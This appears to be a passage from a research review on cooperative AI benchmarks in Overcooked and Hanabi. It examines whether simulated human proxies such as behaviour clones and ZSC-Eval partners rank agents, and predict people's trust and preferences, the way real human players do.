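A beginner may need a partner who handles most of the task, while a good player may find the same partner a nuisance. If a proxy has only one level of skill, agents that suit that level will tend to score higher with it, and an agent can't gain points by adjusting to different partners' abilities. Some agents appear to have the information they would need to adjust. Zhang and colleagues could read a simulated partner's level of skill from CECP's internal state. This doesn't prove that CECP used that information to score higher with people, but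 if an agent did, tests with a single proxy wouldn't show the advantage.

FCP and similar methods use half-trained self-play agents as their less skilled partners. Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, compared such agents with people in Overcooked and found that the agents learn in a different pattern, and that a partly trained agent behaves very differently from a less skilled person. Unlike a beginner, who understands from the instructions that the aim is to deliver soup, a half-trained agent has learned only the actions that have earned it rewards so far.

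This finding is about self-play agents, not clones of people, so it doesn't explain the 2019 proxy's errors. It is a reason not to treat a ranking from tests with a range of half-trained partners as a ranking for people of different abilities. Such tests could also favour methods that train with this kind of partner. Unrealistic weak partners can still be useful in training, as they were for FCP.

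### Speed

An artificial agent can act at every timestep, but people are too slow to do so. The TALENTS experiments used a game designed to run at ten timesteps a second, in which people typically take only three or four actions a second. The 2019 game ran at about 6.7 timesteps a second, so a person acting at the same rate would do nothing on 40% to 55% of timesteps. That is close to the 58% in the recordings, so human speed alone might explain most of the time the clones spend still.

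A clone can copy the human pace reasonably well if the human trial runs at the speed of the recordings. But some researchers slow their agents down for games with people. Yu and colleagues inserted seven idle timesteps before each of the agent's actions because people in their earlier trials had felt uncomfortable with a much faster partner and could contribute little to the score. The researchers describe this change only for the games with people, so the agents probably played faster with the clones.

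Slowing every agent by the same factor can affect their scores differently. An agent that does nearly all the cooking itself might lose half its points if it acts half as often. An agent that divides the work with its partner loses less, because the person continues at the same pace. A proxy test at full speed would then overrate the independent agent. This may partly explain HSP's gain over MEP with people, along with the onions passed over the counter.

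The opposite problem arises when agents play with people at full speed, as they did in the 2019 study. A fast agent can earn a good score while the person does very little. The ranking then depends more on how well each agent cooks alone, which tests with a proxy can measure fairly well even if the proxy imitates people poorly.

Slower play may also change how the agent behaves. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* suggests that limiting how often an agent acts could interfere with its long-term planning. An agent that learned to expect soup to cook over 20 of its own actions may misjudge the timing if it can now take only seven or eight. This would hurt agents that plan ahead more than agents that react to the current situation. This is still a conjecture, but researchers could test it by slowing the agents in the same way when they play with the proxy.

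A partner's slowness doesn't always reverse the ranking. One planning agent in the 2019 study computed the best joint plan by assuming that its partner would move perfectly. Its score fell sharply with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues attributed much of the drop to the proxy's slower, human-like movement. People are slow too, so if this planner ranked low with the proxy, it would probably rank low with people as well.

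### Separating the causes

These causes can partly cancel out. A self-play agent might gain 20 points with people because they learn its habits, and lose 15 because some of them play in ways that were absent from its training. The proxy would then be only 5 points off, but the two effects might not offset each other in another kitchen or with less patient players. A correct ranking in one study therefore doesn't prove that the proxy imitates people well.

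The HSP and MEP results on Counter Circuit show how hard it is to pick out one cause. The clone there played worse than an average person, probably didn't cover all the ways people pass onions, and never learned from its partner. The agents were also slower with people. The test with the onion-passing program makes the clone's lack of variety the best-supported explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

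Researchers could test these explanations separately. They could make the clone pass onions as often as people do and see whether HSP overtakes MEP, or slow the agents in the proxy games to the speed that people experienced. To measure adaptation, they could have people play several games in a row with one agent and check whether scores rise more with rigid agents than with flexible ones between the first game and the last. To test for distribution shift, they could measure how well the clone predicts people's actions in games with each agent, and check whether it misranks the agents for which its predictions are worst.

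## Do other simulated partners reproduce human rankings better?

Among the alternatives to a single cloned human proxy, ZSC-Eval has the best evidence of matching human rankings. It ranked five training methods exactly as people did on Counter Circuit, where the cloned proxy reversed the top three, but it did no better than the proxy on Coordination Ring. Other researchers have built stronger or more varied imitations of people and checked that these play well or predict human moves, but those checks don't show whether the imitations would rank agents as people do.

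### How ZSC-Eval makes its partners

ZSC-Eval needs no human recordings. Wang and colleagues assume that they can describe any partner an agent might meet by what that partner wants, and that they can write this down as a reward. They then make the test partners for each kitchen in four steps:

1. They draw a random reward that encourages or discourages certain events, such as picking up an onion, filling a pot or delivering a soup.
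2. They train two agents together. One receives this special reward and becomes a candidate test partner. The other receives only the ordinary game reward, so it learns to score as highly as it can with that partner.
3. They repeat this to produce up to 194 candidates, and drop any that can't complete a delivery even with the teammate that trained alongside them.
4. They select candidates whose teammates behave as differently as possible, and add earlier, less skilled versions of those candidates. This gives 20 or 30 test partners, depending on the kitchen.

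The special reward is the ordinary game reward $r$ plus a bonus or penalty for each event:

$$r_w = r + \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j,$$

where $\phi_j$ records whether event $j$ has just happened and $w_j$ is its weight. Suppose a partner gains 10 for picking up an onion and loses 20 for delivering a soup. The penalty cancels the shared reward of 20 for a delivery, so this partner fetches onions and leaves the serving to its teammate. Keeping $r$ in the sum discourages sabotage, and a limit of three non-zero weights rules out very odd combinations of preferences.

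The teammate in step 2 approximates the partner's best response, which is the agent that earns the most with that partner:

$$\mathrm{BR}(h) = \arg\max_A J(A,h).$$

Wang and colleagues compare best responses in step 4 because partners can act differently but need the same help. One partner may fetch onions quickly and another slowly, but if neither touches a dish, an agent should serve the soup itself when paired with either one. Including many such partners would reward the same skill repeatedly.

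To measure variety, the researchers count how often each event happens when a best response plays with its partner. These counts form a list $\theta_i$ for each best response, and the similarity of each pair is $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$. The determinant of the matrix $K$ is zero if two lists are identical and grows as the lists become more distinct. Because there are too many possible sets to check, the researchers search for the most varied one with a sampling method that favours large determinants.

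### Scoring against the best response

An agent's score with each test partner is the fraction it earns of what the best response earns. ZSC-Eval combines these fractions into a measure called BR-Prox:

$$\text{BR-Prox}(A) = \operatorname{IQM}_h \frac{J(A,h)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(h),h)}.$$

IQM, the interquartile mean, is the average of the middle half of the values. Dividing an agent's reward by the best response's reward with the same partner keeps a few highly productive partners from dominating the result, but it can also change the ranking. Suppose the best response earns 300 points with one partner and 100 with another. Agent A earns 240 and 30 with them, and agent B earns 180 and 80. A has the higher average reward (135 against 130), but B has the higher average fraction of the best response's reward (0.70 against 0.55).

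Scores with human partners are plain averages of reward, so BR-Prox estimates a slightly different quantity. The interquartile mean also leaves out the lowest quarter of results. With 20 test partners, an agent could fail completely with five of them and those failures would not count, whereas an average over human partners would include them.

The best response is also only an approximation. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) compared Overcooked agents trained in a single kitchen with agents trained across a vast range of kitchens. The broadly trained agents did significantly better in some easier kitchens, so reinforcement learning in those kitchens alone had evidently missed the best response. If training in ZSC-Eval also misses the best response to a partner, every agent's fraction with that partner is too high, and the partner has too much weight in the average.

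### Closer to people in one kitchen

Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of test partner with people: their own partners, the cloned proxy, and a set of self-play agents. The first two columns of numbers are their published Spearman coefficients, and the others are calculated from their printed ranks.

| Test partner | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring without HSP | Counter Circuit without HSP | Pairs in the human order (of 20) |
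|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 19 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 13 |

On Coordination Ring, the ZSC-Eval partners and the human proxy gave identical rankings, so ZSC-Eval's advantage comes entirely from how it ranked HSP, FCP and MEP on Counter Circuit. It put these three in the same order as real people did, which a random ranking would do one time in six. This result is encouraging, but a second study could easily remove the difference.

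The self-play partners did badly for another reason. Testing with them placed COLE second on Coordination Ring and first on Counter Circuit, although it ranked fourth with people on both. Excluding the self-play agent, which is easy to rank last, only five of the remaining twelve pairs were in the right order, one fewer than expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues found that separately trained groups of self-play agents behave much alike, so these test partners also resemble the ones FCP is trained with. Using many simulated partners isn't enough if they miss the differences that matter to people.

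The comparison also changes both the partners and the scoring, since ZSC-Eval uses BR-Prox. With a single proxy, dividing by the best response's score wouldn't change the ranking, because every agent's score would be divided by the same number, but with many partners it can. Wang and colleagues also chart plain average rewards with their partners, but don't report how well that ranking correlates with the ranking with people. That correlation would show whether the better match on Counter Circuit came from the partners or the scoring.

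ZSC-Eval's perfect score on Counter Circuit is also based on one set of agents and one group of people. The human results in the GAMMA study rank FCP and MEP in the opposite order.

### Does ZSC-Eval favour HSP?

HSP trains agents with simulated partners that pursue private rewards, and Wang and colleagues write that these partners are built "analogously" to the test partners in ZSC-Eval. HSP makes a pool of agents with event-based rewards, selects half of them and mixes them with partners from MEP. ZSC-Eval uses a narrower range of rewards and selects partners by best response, but an agent trained with HSP has still practised with partners similar to those in the test.

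Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of other tests, warning that results become less reliable when researchers generate training and test partners in the same way. With the ZSC-Eval partners, HSP ranked first in 13 of 27 rankings across nine kitchens and three population sizes, followed by MEP with eight. People played in only two of those kitchens, so most of HSP's wins have no human result to support them.

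The human results answer part of the objection. People ranked HSP first on Counter Circuit, which matches the ranking from the ZSC-Eval partners. Yu and colleagues' volunteers also scored higher with HSP than with MEP on that layout. On Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval ranked HSP one place too high. This could reflect a bias towards HSP, but the cloned proxy, which has no such link to HSP, also ranked it one place too high.

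Without HSP, ZSC-Eval exactly matches the human ranking of the other four methods in both kitchens, so its success doesn't depend on favouring HSP. But its advantage over the proxy shrinks to a single pair, FCP and MEP on Counter Circuit.

A correct result for HSP doesn't prove that ZSC-Eval is fair to it, because a test biased towards HSP also gives the right result when HSP is the best agent. A kitchen where people do poorly with HSP would be a better check. If ZSC-Eval ranked HSP first there, bias would be a likely cause.

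Anyone using ZSC-Eval for another task must also choose the events. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this takes careful work and a good understanding of the task, and that their events may not capture every kind of partner. No test partner will have a preference that the designers didn't think of. Cloning, by contrast, can pick up habits that nobody anticipated, but only if they occur often enough in the recordings.

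### Human proxies for Hanabi

The 2019 Overcooked proxies learned from a few games per kitchen and often got stuck. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built much stronger proxies for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

Players try to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. On a turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or number in a teammate's hand. Giving a hint uses one of eight tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. Each correctly played card is worth a point, so the maximum is 25, but three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

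Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so experienced players agree on conventions that give hints extra meaning. An agent that doesn't know these conventions may play the wrong card after a hint that a human teammate would understand. A few such misunderstandings can lose the game, whereas in Overcooked a person can often walk round a confused partner.

The researchers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. The games all follow one family of conventions, from which players learn and combine different techniques. The researchers first trained clones to predict each player's next move. Unlike the 2019 Overcooked clones, these have a memory of the game so far, so they can respond to what a partner has done.

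The clones were still fragile. When three-player clones played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 66% to 76% of games. The team therefore improved them by self-play, while penalising them for drifting away from the original clone. In simplified notation, training minimises

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{game}} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}).$$

$L_{\text{game}}$ is lower when the proxy plays better. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the proxy gives every move the same probability as the clone does, and grows as their probabilities diverge. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms and was between 0.1 and 0.3 for the final proxies. Without the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalty, the agents quickly lost the ability to play well, and they coordinated badly with both the clones and the finished proxies.

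Training with the penalty nearly eliminated the failures. The three-player proxies scored zero in at most 0.34% of games and averaged about 21 points with one another, compared with 22.9 in the human recordings. The two-player proxies averaged 22.8, compared with 23.1 in the recordings.

To check that the proxies still played like people, Dizdarević and colleagues paired them with the original clones. These teams did much better than the clones alone, although some games still failed completely. This shows that the proxies kept conventions that work with the clones, but it's weaker evidence that they play like people, because each proxy started out as a clone and its training penalised it for changing.

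The recordings also come from a particular kind of player. The lowest scores are 1 point in two-player games and 2 in three-player games, so no recorded game ended in zero. The proxies may represent committed players on one website better than beginners who haven't learned the conventions.

### A leaderboard without a human ranking

Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server. Researchers can use 3,079 of the human games to develop agents. To evaluate them, they register an experiment and receive a private key for a single run of 1,000 games, and the results go on a public leaderboard. This limited access makes it hard to tune an agent to the proxies, but doesn't test whether the resulting ranking is right.

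The first leaderboard shows how much the order can depend on the setting. These are the average scores with the proxies:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| FCP | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
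| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Off-belief learning trains an agent to play well without relying on private conventions. Other-play trains an agent to avoid arbitrary choices that a separately trained partner wouldn't share. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games per setting because of its cost.

For the eight agents that played in both settings, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.05. The best response to a clone fell from first of the eight to fifth, while DeepSeek-R1 with the conventions rose from sixth to first. Even within the two-player game, FCP has a slightly higher average score than other-play but a lower median (16 versus 19). The changes in rank may reflect real differences between the settings or may be partly a product of the proxies, and the only way to find out is to test the agents with people.

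Dizdarević and colleagues did not rank any of these agents with real people, so we cannot calculate how well their leaderboard correlates with human rankings. They call direct play with people the "ultimate validation" of their proxies and leave it for future work.

Their results also show that access to the proxies' data can raise an agent's score. A best response trained with a clone based on the entire dataset averaged 22.59 with the two-player proxies, compared with 19.41 when the clone was based on only the small public part. The higher score would have beaten off-belief learning. As with PPO-BC in Overcooked, part of the gain may come from quirks that the clone shares with the proxies. Restricting the data prevents agents on the leaderboard from having this advantage.

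### Generative models and clones that start out competent

GAMMA's generative model can produce partners with many styles, so it could also be used to test agents. A researcher could encode new human games, generate partners with similar styles, and test every agent with the same set of partners. This set could cover more styles than a single clone does. But Liang and colleagues used the model only to train agents, so they don't report how agents would rank when tested with its partners.

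A test would need changes to their method for making human-like partners. It draws styles from a normal distribution around the average encoded human game, $\mathcal{N}(\bar z, I)$. The researchers fixed the spread $I$ in advance instead of estimating it from people. A fixed spread may suit training, where extra variety can help, but a ranking depends on how common each style is. If people fall into two groups, the average may not match how anyone plays.

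A generative model can also miss strategies that are absent from the games it learns from. Liang and colleagues report that CoMeDi's simulated partners never learned to use tomatoes on Multi-strategy Counter, and neither did GAMMA when it learned from them. Tests with partners from that model would not have measured whether an agent could help a person make tomato soup. They might also favour agents trained with GAMMA, for the same reason that ZSC-Eval might favour HSP.

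The optimal behaviour prior is meant to make the clone more skilled. Ordinary cloning starts with a randomly initialised network, which must learn both how the game works and how people play it from a few recordings. Yang and colleagues instead retrain a self-play agent that already cooks well across many kitchens on human data. They assume that people play more like a skilled agent than a random one, so the agent can use the recordings to learn how people fall short of skilled play.

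The researchers tested this with a simulated "ground truth" human instead of real people, which played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens. They trained clones on half of these games, then tested the clones in five new kitchens. Ordinary clones, paired with copies of themselves, delivered no soup in any of the new kitchens. Clones that began as skilled agents scored much closer to the simulated human.

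Agents that practised with these improved clones also scored highest with the simulated human on almost all the layouts, though sometimes by small margins. Agents that practised with the ordinary clones did worse than self-play agents. A better model of a person can therefore help train a better partner, at least in simulation. Yang and colleagues didn't use the clones to rank a separate set of agents. A clone that starts out as a self-play agent could also keep some of that agent's behaviour and so inflate the scores of other self-play agents.

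### Partners that adapt or have several styles

TALENTS sorts its training partners into styles, so a researcher could rank agents separately with partners of each style, then weight the rankings by how often people play that way. The researcher would first need to check the styles against human games, because a simulated style may not match how any group of people plays.

So far, the human results are for TALENTS as the agent being tested. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), which reports on 119 participants, TALENTS scored significantly higher with people than both GAMMA and an agent trained as a best response to a population. This supports using styles to train an agent, but doesn't test whether simulated partners based on those styles produce the same rankings of other agents as people do.

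The Hanabi proxies can react during a game because they remember earlier moves, and Dizdarević and colleagues expect them to take account of a partner that uses a different convention. But they were trained on the play of people who shared one family of conventions, and then with copies of themselves, so they had little opportunity to learn how a person adjusts to a partner who uses other conventions. They also don't carry over what they learn from one game to the next.

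A language model might provide varied partners without new recordings, since a researcher can describe a style of play in words. On the two-player leaderboard, describing the conventions to DeepSeek-R1 raised its average score from 5.43 to 9.91. But its median score was still zero, so it would have been a poor substitute for the experienced players in the recordings. Newer models may play much better, but a researcher would still have to compare agent rankings obtained with a model as the partner to those obtained with people before showing that it can replace them in a test.

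*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) plans a more direct check. It says researchers rarely test whether rankings with synthetic partners predict coordination with people. In its planned study, 100 people will play alone and with four types of agent. The analysis will compare each person's scores with their own baseline to remove differences in general skill.

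The planned comparisons are between the proposed agent and each of the other three, so they mainly test whether it outperforms them. The data should also allow a comparison of the full ranking, but four agents are very few for that purpose.

### Predicting moves, resembling people and ranking agents

A test partner can do well by predicting what people do next, by resembling people in its overall play, or by ranking agents in the order that people would. Researchers most often check the first two because they can do so with existing recordings.

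A clone can predict actions accurately and still lack basic competence. Yang and colleagues' ordinary and improved clones had almost the same prediction loss, but the ordinary ones never finished a soup. Their loss was low largely because they gave too much probability to waiting, which the simulated human did most of the time.

In Hanabi, the partners that predicted human moves more accurately played worse. The two-player clones gave the highest probability to the move the human made 66% to 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the final proxies. With three players, the clones did so about 51% of the time and the proxies 43% to 44%, but the clones lost most of their three-player games.

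A rough calculation shows how this can happen. A two-player game in the recordings lasts about 66 turns, or 33 per player. Suppose a proxy plays a wrong card on 2% of its turns, at random, and its partner never does. The proxy will make three such mistakes, and so lose, in about 3% of games. If it plays a wrong card on 5% of its turns, it will lose about 23%. A difference of only three percentage points in accuracy can therefore change the ranking if some agents' hints cause more of these mistakes than others' do.

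Matching people's average behavior is also a limited check on a proxy. Dizdarević and colleagues measured how often players gave a hint when they could. The rate was 47% in the two-player recordings, and 45% and 48% for the two proxies. They also measured how much players knew about the cards they played, and found close agreement. The proxies' figures come from games with copies of themselves, so they don't show how a proxy plays with an unfamiliar agent.

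A model that matches humans' total score isn't necessarily a good stand-in for people either. Yang and colleagues point out that it could match human reward by memorising the recorded games, and then might have no sensible response when a tested agent does something new.

A partner may also rank agents correctly without playing like a human. Wang and colleagues built partners with artificial preferences and no training on human games, and these matched the human order on Counter Circuit better than the clone did. This could happen if the partners test the same skills that people need from an agent, such as receiving onions across a counter. A result from one kitchen can't establish that human-likeness is unnecessary, but it is a reason to test rankings directly.

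Researchers could run such a test on all seven agents with the games from ZSC-Eval's human study. They could build several clones that differ in how well they predict human moves and how closely they match human scores, then rank the agents with each clone. If the better predictors consistently gave rankings closer to the human one, teams could use prediction accuracy to choose a proxy. Otherwise, they would need some games with people before trusting any new proxy's ranking.

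## Do proxy scores predict which partner people trust and prefer?

When agents play with real people, researchers can record the score and also ask the players what they thought of their partner. A human proxy outputs only moves, so it doesn't provide these opinions. Predicting people's opinions from a proxy score usually means assuming that the proxy score predicts the score with people, and that the score with people predicts how they rate the agent. The second assumption holds fairly well when agents differ widely in quality and much less well when their scores are close.

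Two fairly strong links can also make a weak chain. Let $a$ be the correlation between proxy scores and human scores over a set of agents, and $b$ the correlation between human scores and ratings. The correlation between proxy scores and ratings must then lie in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

If $a$ is 0.60, the value ZSC-Eval found for the proxy on Counter Circuit, and $b$ is an invented 0.80, the range runs from 0 to 0.96. The midpoint, 0.48, is the right value if the proxy score gives no information about ratings beyond what it gives about the human score. A proxy with these two correlations could be useless or almost perfect for predicting opinions, and the only way to find out is to compare its scores with the ratings directly.

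### How researchers ask about a partner

The most common tool is the Likert item, a statement or question with a few ordered answers. After each game in the GAMMA study, Liang and colleagues asked people to rate the agent's ability to coordinate with them, from "very poor" to "very good". They also asked people how much they agreed that the agent had adapted to them, acted like a human and been frustrating.

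Zhang and colleagues used seven such items to compare CECP with its rivals. The items come from *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha et al., 2025), which introduced CEC. People rated whether the agent adapted to them, was consistent, acted like a human, got in their way, frustrated them, was enjoyable to play with, and coordinated well. Separate items are useful because a consistent agent can still get in people's way.

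The TALENTS study, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, measured a wider range of outcomes, using five questionnaires on seven-point scales to cover workload, team fluency (how smoothly the two partners' actions fit together), trust, coordination and satisfaction. It measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire from 1988 about mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. Lower scores are better because they mean the work felt easier. Because one question is about the person's own success, a good team score can lower the reported workload even if the partner was tiring to work with.

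A known weakness of ratings is that some people give every agent the same score. A forced ranking avoids this. In the ZSC-Eval study, Wang and colleagues had people drag pictures of the seven agents into order, adding each agent to the list after playing with it. But a ranking doesn't show how much more someone likes one agent than another. People have to rank one agent above another even if they find them equally good, and they have to put one first even if they dislike all seven.

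The newest study, *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), tested an agent that predicts the moves that would best suit a partner from their last five games together. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The 36 participants rated four agents for collaboration and adaptivity and picked the best one.

| Study | People | Time with an agent before the questions | What people answered |
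|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 145 | One game of about a minute | A ranking of seven agents by cooperation ability |
| GAMMA | 80 | One game of 60 seconds | Coordination, adaptation, human-likeness, frustration |
| CECP | 73 | One game of 200 timesteps | Seven items, including consistency and enjoyment |
| TALENTS | 119 | One round of four minutes | Workload, fluency, trust, coordination, satisfaction |
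| CooT | 36 | Eight games in a row | Collaboration, adaptivity, best agent |

Most of these answers are first impressions. After one minute, a person can tell whether an agent keeps blocking the corridor, but has had few chances to rely on it when it matters, which is what trust usually means. Only the CooT study let people play with one agent long enough to learn its habits before judging it. None of the five studies asked people to rate helpfulness separately, though people often mention it in their written comments.

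### Measuring fluency without a questionnaire

Researchers can also measure fluency from the record of a game. Guy Hoffman's *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2019) sets out four measures for people and robots that share a workspace. Human idle time and robot idle time are the shares of task time that each partner spends inactive. Concurrent activity is the share in which both are active. Functional delay is the total time between one partner finishing a step and the other starting the next, as a share of task time.

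Let $h_t$ be 1 if the person is active at timestep $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $g_t$ be the same for the agent. Over $T$ timesteps,

$$\text{human idle time} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t, \qquad \text{concurrent activity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t\,g_t.$$

These measures don't depend on opinions, so a team can calculate them from games with a proxy. They can also distinguish agents with the same score. For example, two agents might both score 160 points, even though the person waits for 60% of the game with one and 20% with the other.

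But it isn't obvious which of these agents people would like better. A beginner may be glad to wait while the agent cooks, while a good player may be bored. One person in the GAMMA study praised a version of PPO-BC by saying, "All I did was put onions out and he did the rest", even though idle time would count against that agent.

The measures also mean something different in games with a clone. If a clone does nothing on 58% of timesteps, as people did in the 2019 recordings, concurrent activity can't exceed 42%, however active the agent is. The rule that makes a stuck clone take random actions would inflate the measure, because those moves would count as activity.

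It would make more sense to count whole tasks as activity, since a player carrying an onion to a pot is busy even between key presses. Functional delay measured with the clone should best predict functional delay with a real person when it depends mainly on the agent, such as the time an onion lies on the counter before the agent collects it. But the clone has to put onions there often enough for this delay to be measurable.

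A user study in Hoffman's paper links the objective measures to people's impressions of fluency. That link was found with robots and may not hold in a fast video game where one partner can act several times a second. The five studies in the table compare their ratings with scores, not with idle time or delays, so they can't show how well these measures match reported fluency in Overcooked.

### Where scores and opinions agree

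Wang and colleagues found that participants in the ZSC-Eval study ranked the seven agents in an order generally consistent with the rankings by score. This is the largest comparison of its kind, with two rankings from each of 145 people, but the design made agreement likely. The current score was on the screen during each game, and participants earned a bonus for high scores. The instructions told them to rank the agents "according to their performance", which they could have done by remembering the seven scores, although the ranking page itself asked how they felt about each agent's ability to cooperate.

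Hiding the score from half the participants would show how much seeing it affects their rankings. If their rankings matched the scores less well than those of the other half, part of the agreement came from displaying the score. If both halves' rankings matched the scores equally well, people can evidently tell a good partner from a bad one without seeing the score.

The study of FCP by Strouse and colleagues supports a link from proxy scores to both scores with people and people's preferences, at least for the top-ranked agent. FCP ranked first with the proxy and with people, and people strongly preferred it to the other agents. In 2026, CECP also ranked first with both the proxy and people, and Zhang and colleagues report that people rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way than its rivals.

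Zhang and colleagues compared ratings within each person, using a test based on how often and how strongly someone rated one agent above another. This removes differences between generous and harsh raters. But seven items and five rivals make 35 comparisons, and one or two would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if there were no real differences. The overall pattern is therefore better evidence than any single item.

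In the GAMMA study, coordination ratings mostly followed the scores. Human-adaptive GAMMA scored highest on both layouts and received consistently good ratings. FCP, which had the lowest score on Counter Circuit, drew comments such as "He got in the way and didn't help at all." FCP with GAMMA scored more than twice as high on that layout, and people found it better at coordinating, more adaptive and less frustrating.

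A proxy that identifies very weak agents would therefore probably identify agents that people dislike, but predicting which of two competent partners people will trust is harder.

### Where they part

Two agents in the GAMMA study had better ratings than their scores suggest. CoMeDi ranked seventh of nine on Counter Circuit, with 56.9 points, yet people rated its coordination there highly. On Multi-strategy Counter, people rated PPO-BC with GAMMA more positively than plain PPO-BC, although its average score was slightly lower. That difference in score could be chance, so the safest reading is that people rated the two agents differently even though their scores did not clearly differ.

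Some agents' scores also rose without a clear rise in their ratings. Liang and colleagues name three agents that people consistently rated above their baselines for coordination: FCP with GAMMA, PPO-BC with GAMMA, and human-adaptive GAMMA. CoMeDi with GAMMA isn't among them, although adding GAMMA significantly raised CoMeDi's score on both layouts. This may be because CoMeDi already had a high rating on Counter Circuit, which left less room for improvement.

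The TALENTS results are harder to interpret. With people, TALENTS scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and the best-response agent, BR. For fluency and trust, the paper reports significant differences only between TALENTS and BR, yet it also states that TALENTS was rated significantly better than both. The shorter account of the same study, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, likewise concludes that people preferred TALENTS to the baselines on fluency and trust, but the reported tests don't support that claim for GAMMA.

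We can't conclude that people trusted TALENTS and GAMMA equally, because the ratings came from fewer people than the scores. The researchers discarded answers from anyone who failed a trap question. With $N$ people spread over three layouts and each playing with three agents, the standard analysis has $2(N-3)$ degrees of freedom for error. The paper gives 166 for scores and 122 for ratings, which implies roughly 86 and 64 people.

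Going from 86 people to 64 widens the margin of error by about 16%, all else equal. That could hide a small difference in trust but not a large one. The evidence for any effect on trust is also modest (p = 0.04, compared with p = 0.003 for scores). So the study supports a clear ranking by score, with TALENTS first, but the ranking by trust is certain only for TALENTS and BR.

Team scores and people's preferences differed most sharply in Hanabi. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu and colleagues (2021) had people play with two agents without telling them which was which. One agent, SmartBot, follows rules that a programmer wrote, and the other had learned to play by other-play. The teams' scores did not differ statistically significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly all the subjective measures, including trust, teamwork and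 how well they understood the agent. They generally viewed the learned agent negatively.

A proxy that perfectly predicted the human scores in this study would have scored the two agents about equally, so it would have given a team that cared about its users' opinions no reason to choose SmartBot.

### Four agents with all three measures

The CooT study comes closest to testing whether proxy scores predict both performance with people and their ratings, because it reports all three for the same four methods on Coordination Ring. The simulated partners are trained agents with private preferences, made in much the same way as those in ZSC-Eval, so the study doesn't test a proxy cloned from human behavior. Its BC agent is also unusual because it imitates trained agents instead of people.

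| Agent | Score with simulated partners | Human score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Votes for best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| BC | 26.2 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

The Spearman coefficients calculated from these figures are −0.40 between the simulated and human scores, 0.80 between the human scores and the collaboration ratings, and 0.20 between the simulated scores and those ratings. HSP scored highest with the simulated partners but lowest with people. CooT ranked third with the simulated partners, but half of the participants voted for it.

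However, the simulated scores of HSP, MEP and CooT are too close to rank the three agents reliably. They span less than 3 points, and HSP's score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 10. If the three agents could have finished in any order, the correlation coefficient between simulated scores and collaboration ratings could have been anywhere from 0.20 to 1. HSP may also have had an advantage in simulation because its training partners resemble the test partners. CooT also learned from similar partners, so this can't explain why CooT ranked below HSP.

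BC scored about 10 points more than HSP with people, or half a soup per game, but people rated it lower for both collaboration and adaptivity. BC had also scored well below HSP with simulated partners, so for this pair the simulated ranking matched people's ratings but not the agents' scores with people. Those scores are uncertain enough (51.0 ± 3.8 for BC and 40.5 ± 5.2 for HSP) that the reversal may be noise, but there is a plausible reason for it.

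A single ranking based on average ratings only roughly describes these participants' preferences. HSP and BC each got five votes, although HSP had better average ratings, and five of the 36 participants voted the lowest-rated agent the best of the four.

### People cover for a poor partner

Liang and colleagues collected ratings because a score can't show whether an agent was frustrating or cumbersome to play with, as people can make up for an unhelpful partner.

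If a team needs to deliver eight soups, an agent that cooks six leaves two to the person, while an agent that cooks three leaves five. Both games end with 160 points if the person manages the extra work, so the score doesn't show that the person worked harder with the second agent. Workload and frustration should therefore separate these agents better than the score does. In Forced Coordination, people have less chance to compensate for a weak partner, so scores should follow their opinions more closely.

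A clone doesn't work harder because its partner is idle. With the agent that cooks three soups, it may add only its usual two, for a total of five. The proxy score could then predict frustration better than the human score does, because it still includes the shortfall that a person would have made up. This would explain the result for BC and HSP in the CooT study. The two-step argument can therefore lead us to underrate a proxy, because the proxy's failure to behave like a person lowers its agreement with human scores but may raise its agreement with people's opinions.

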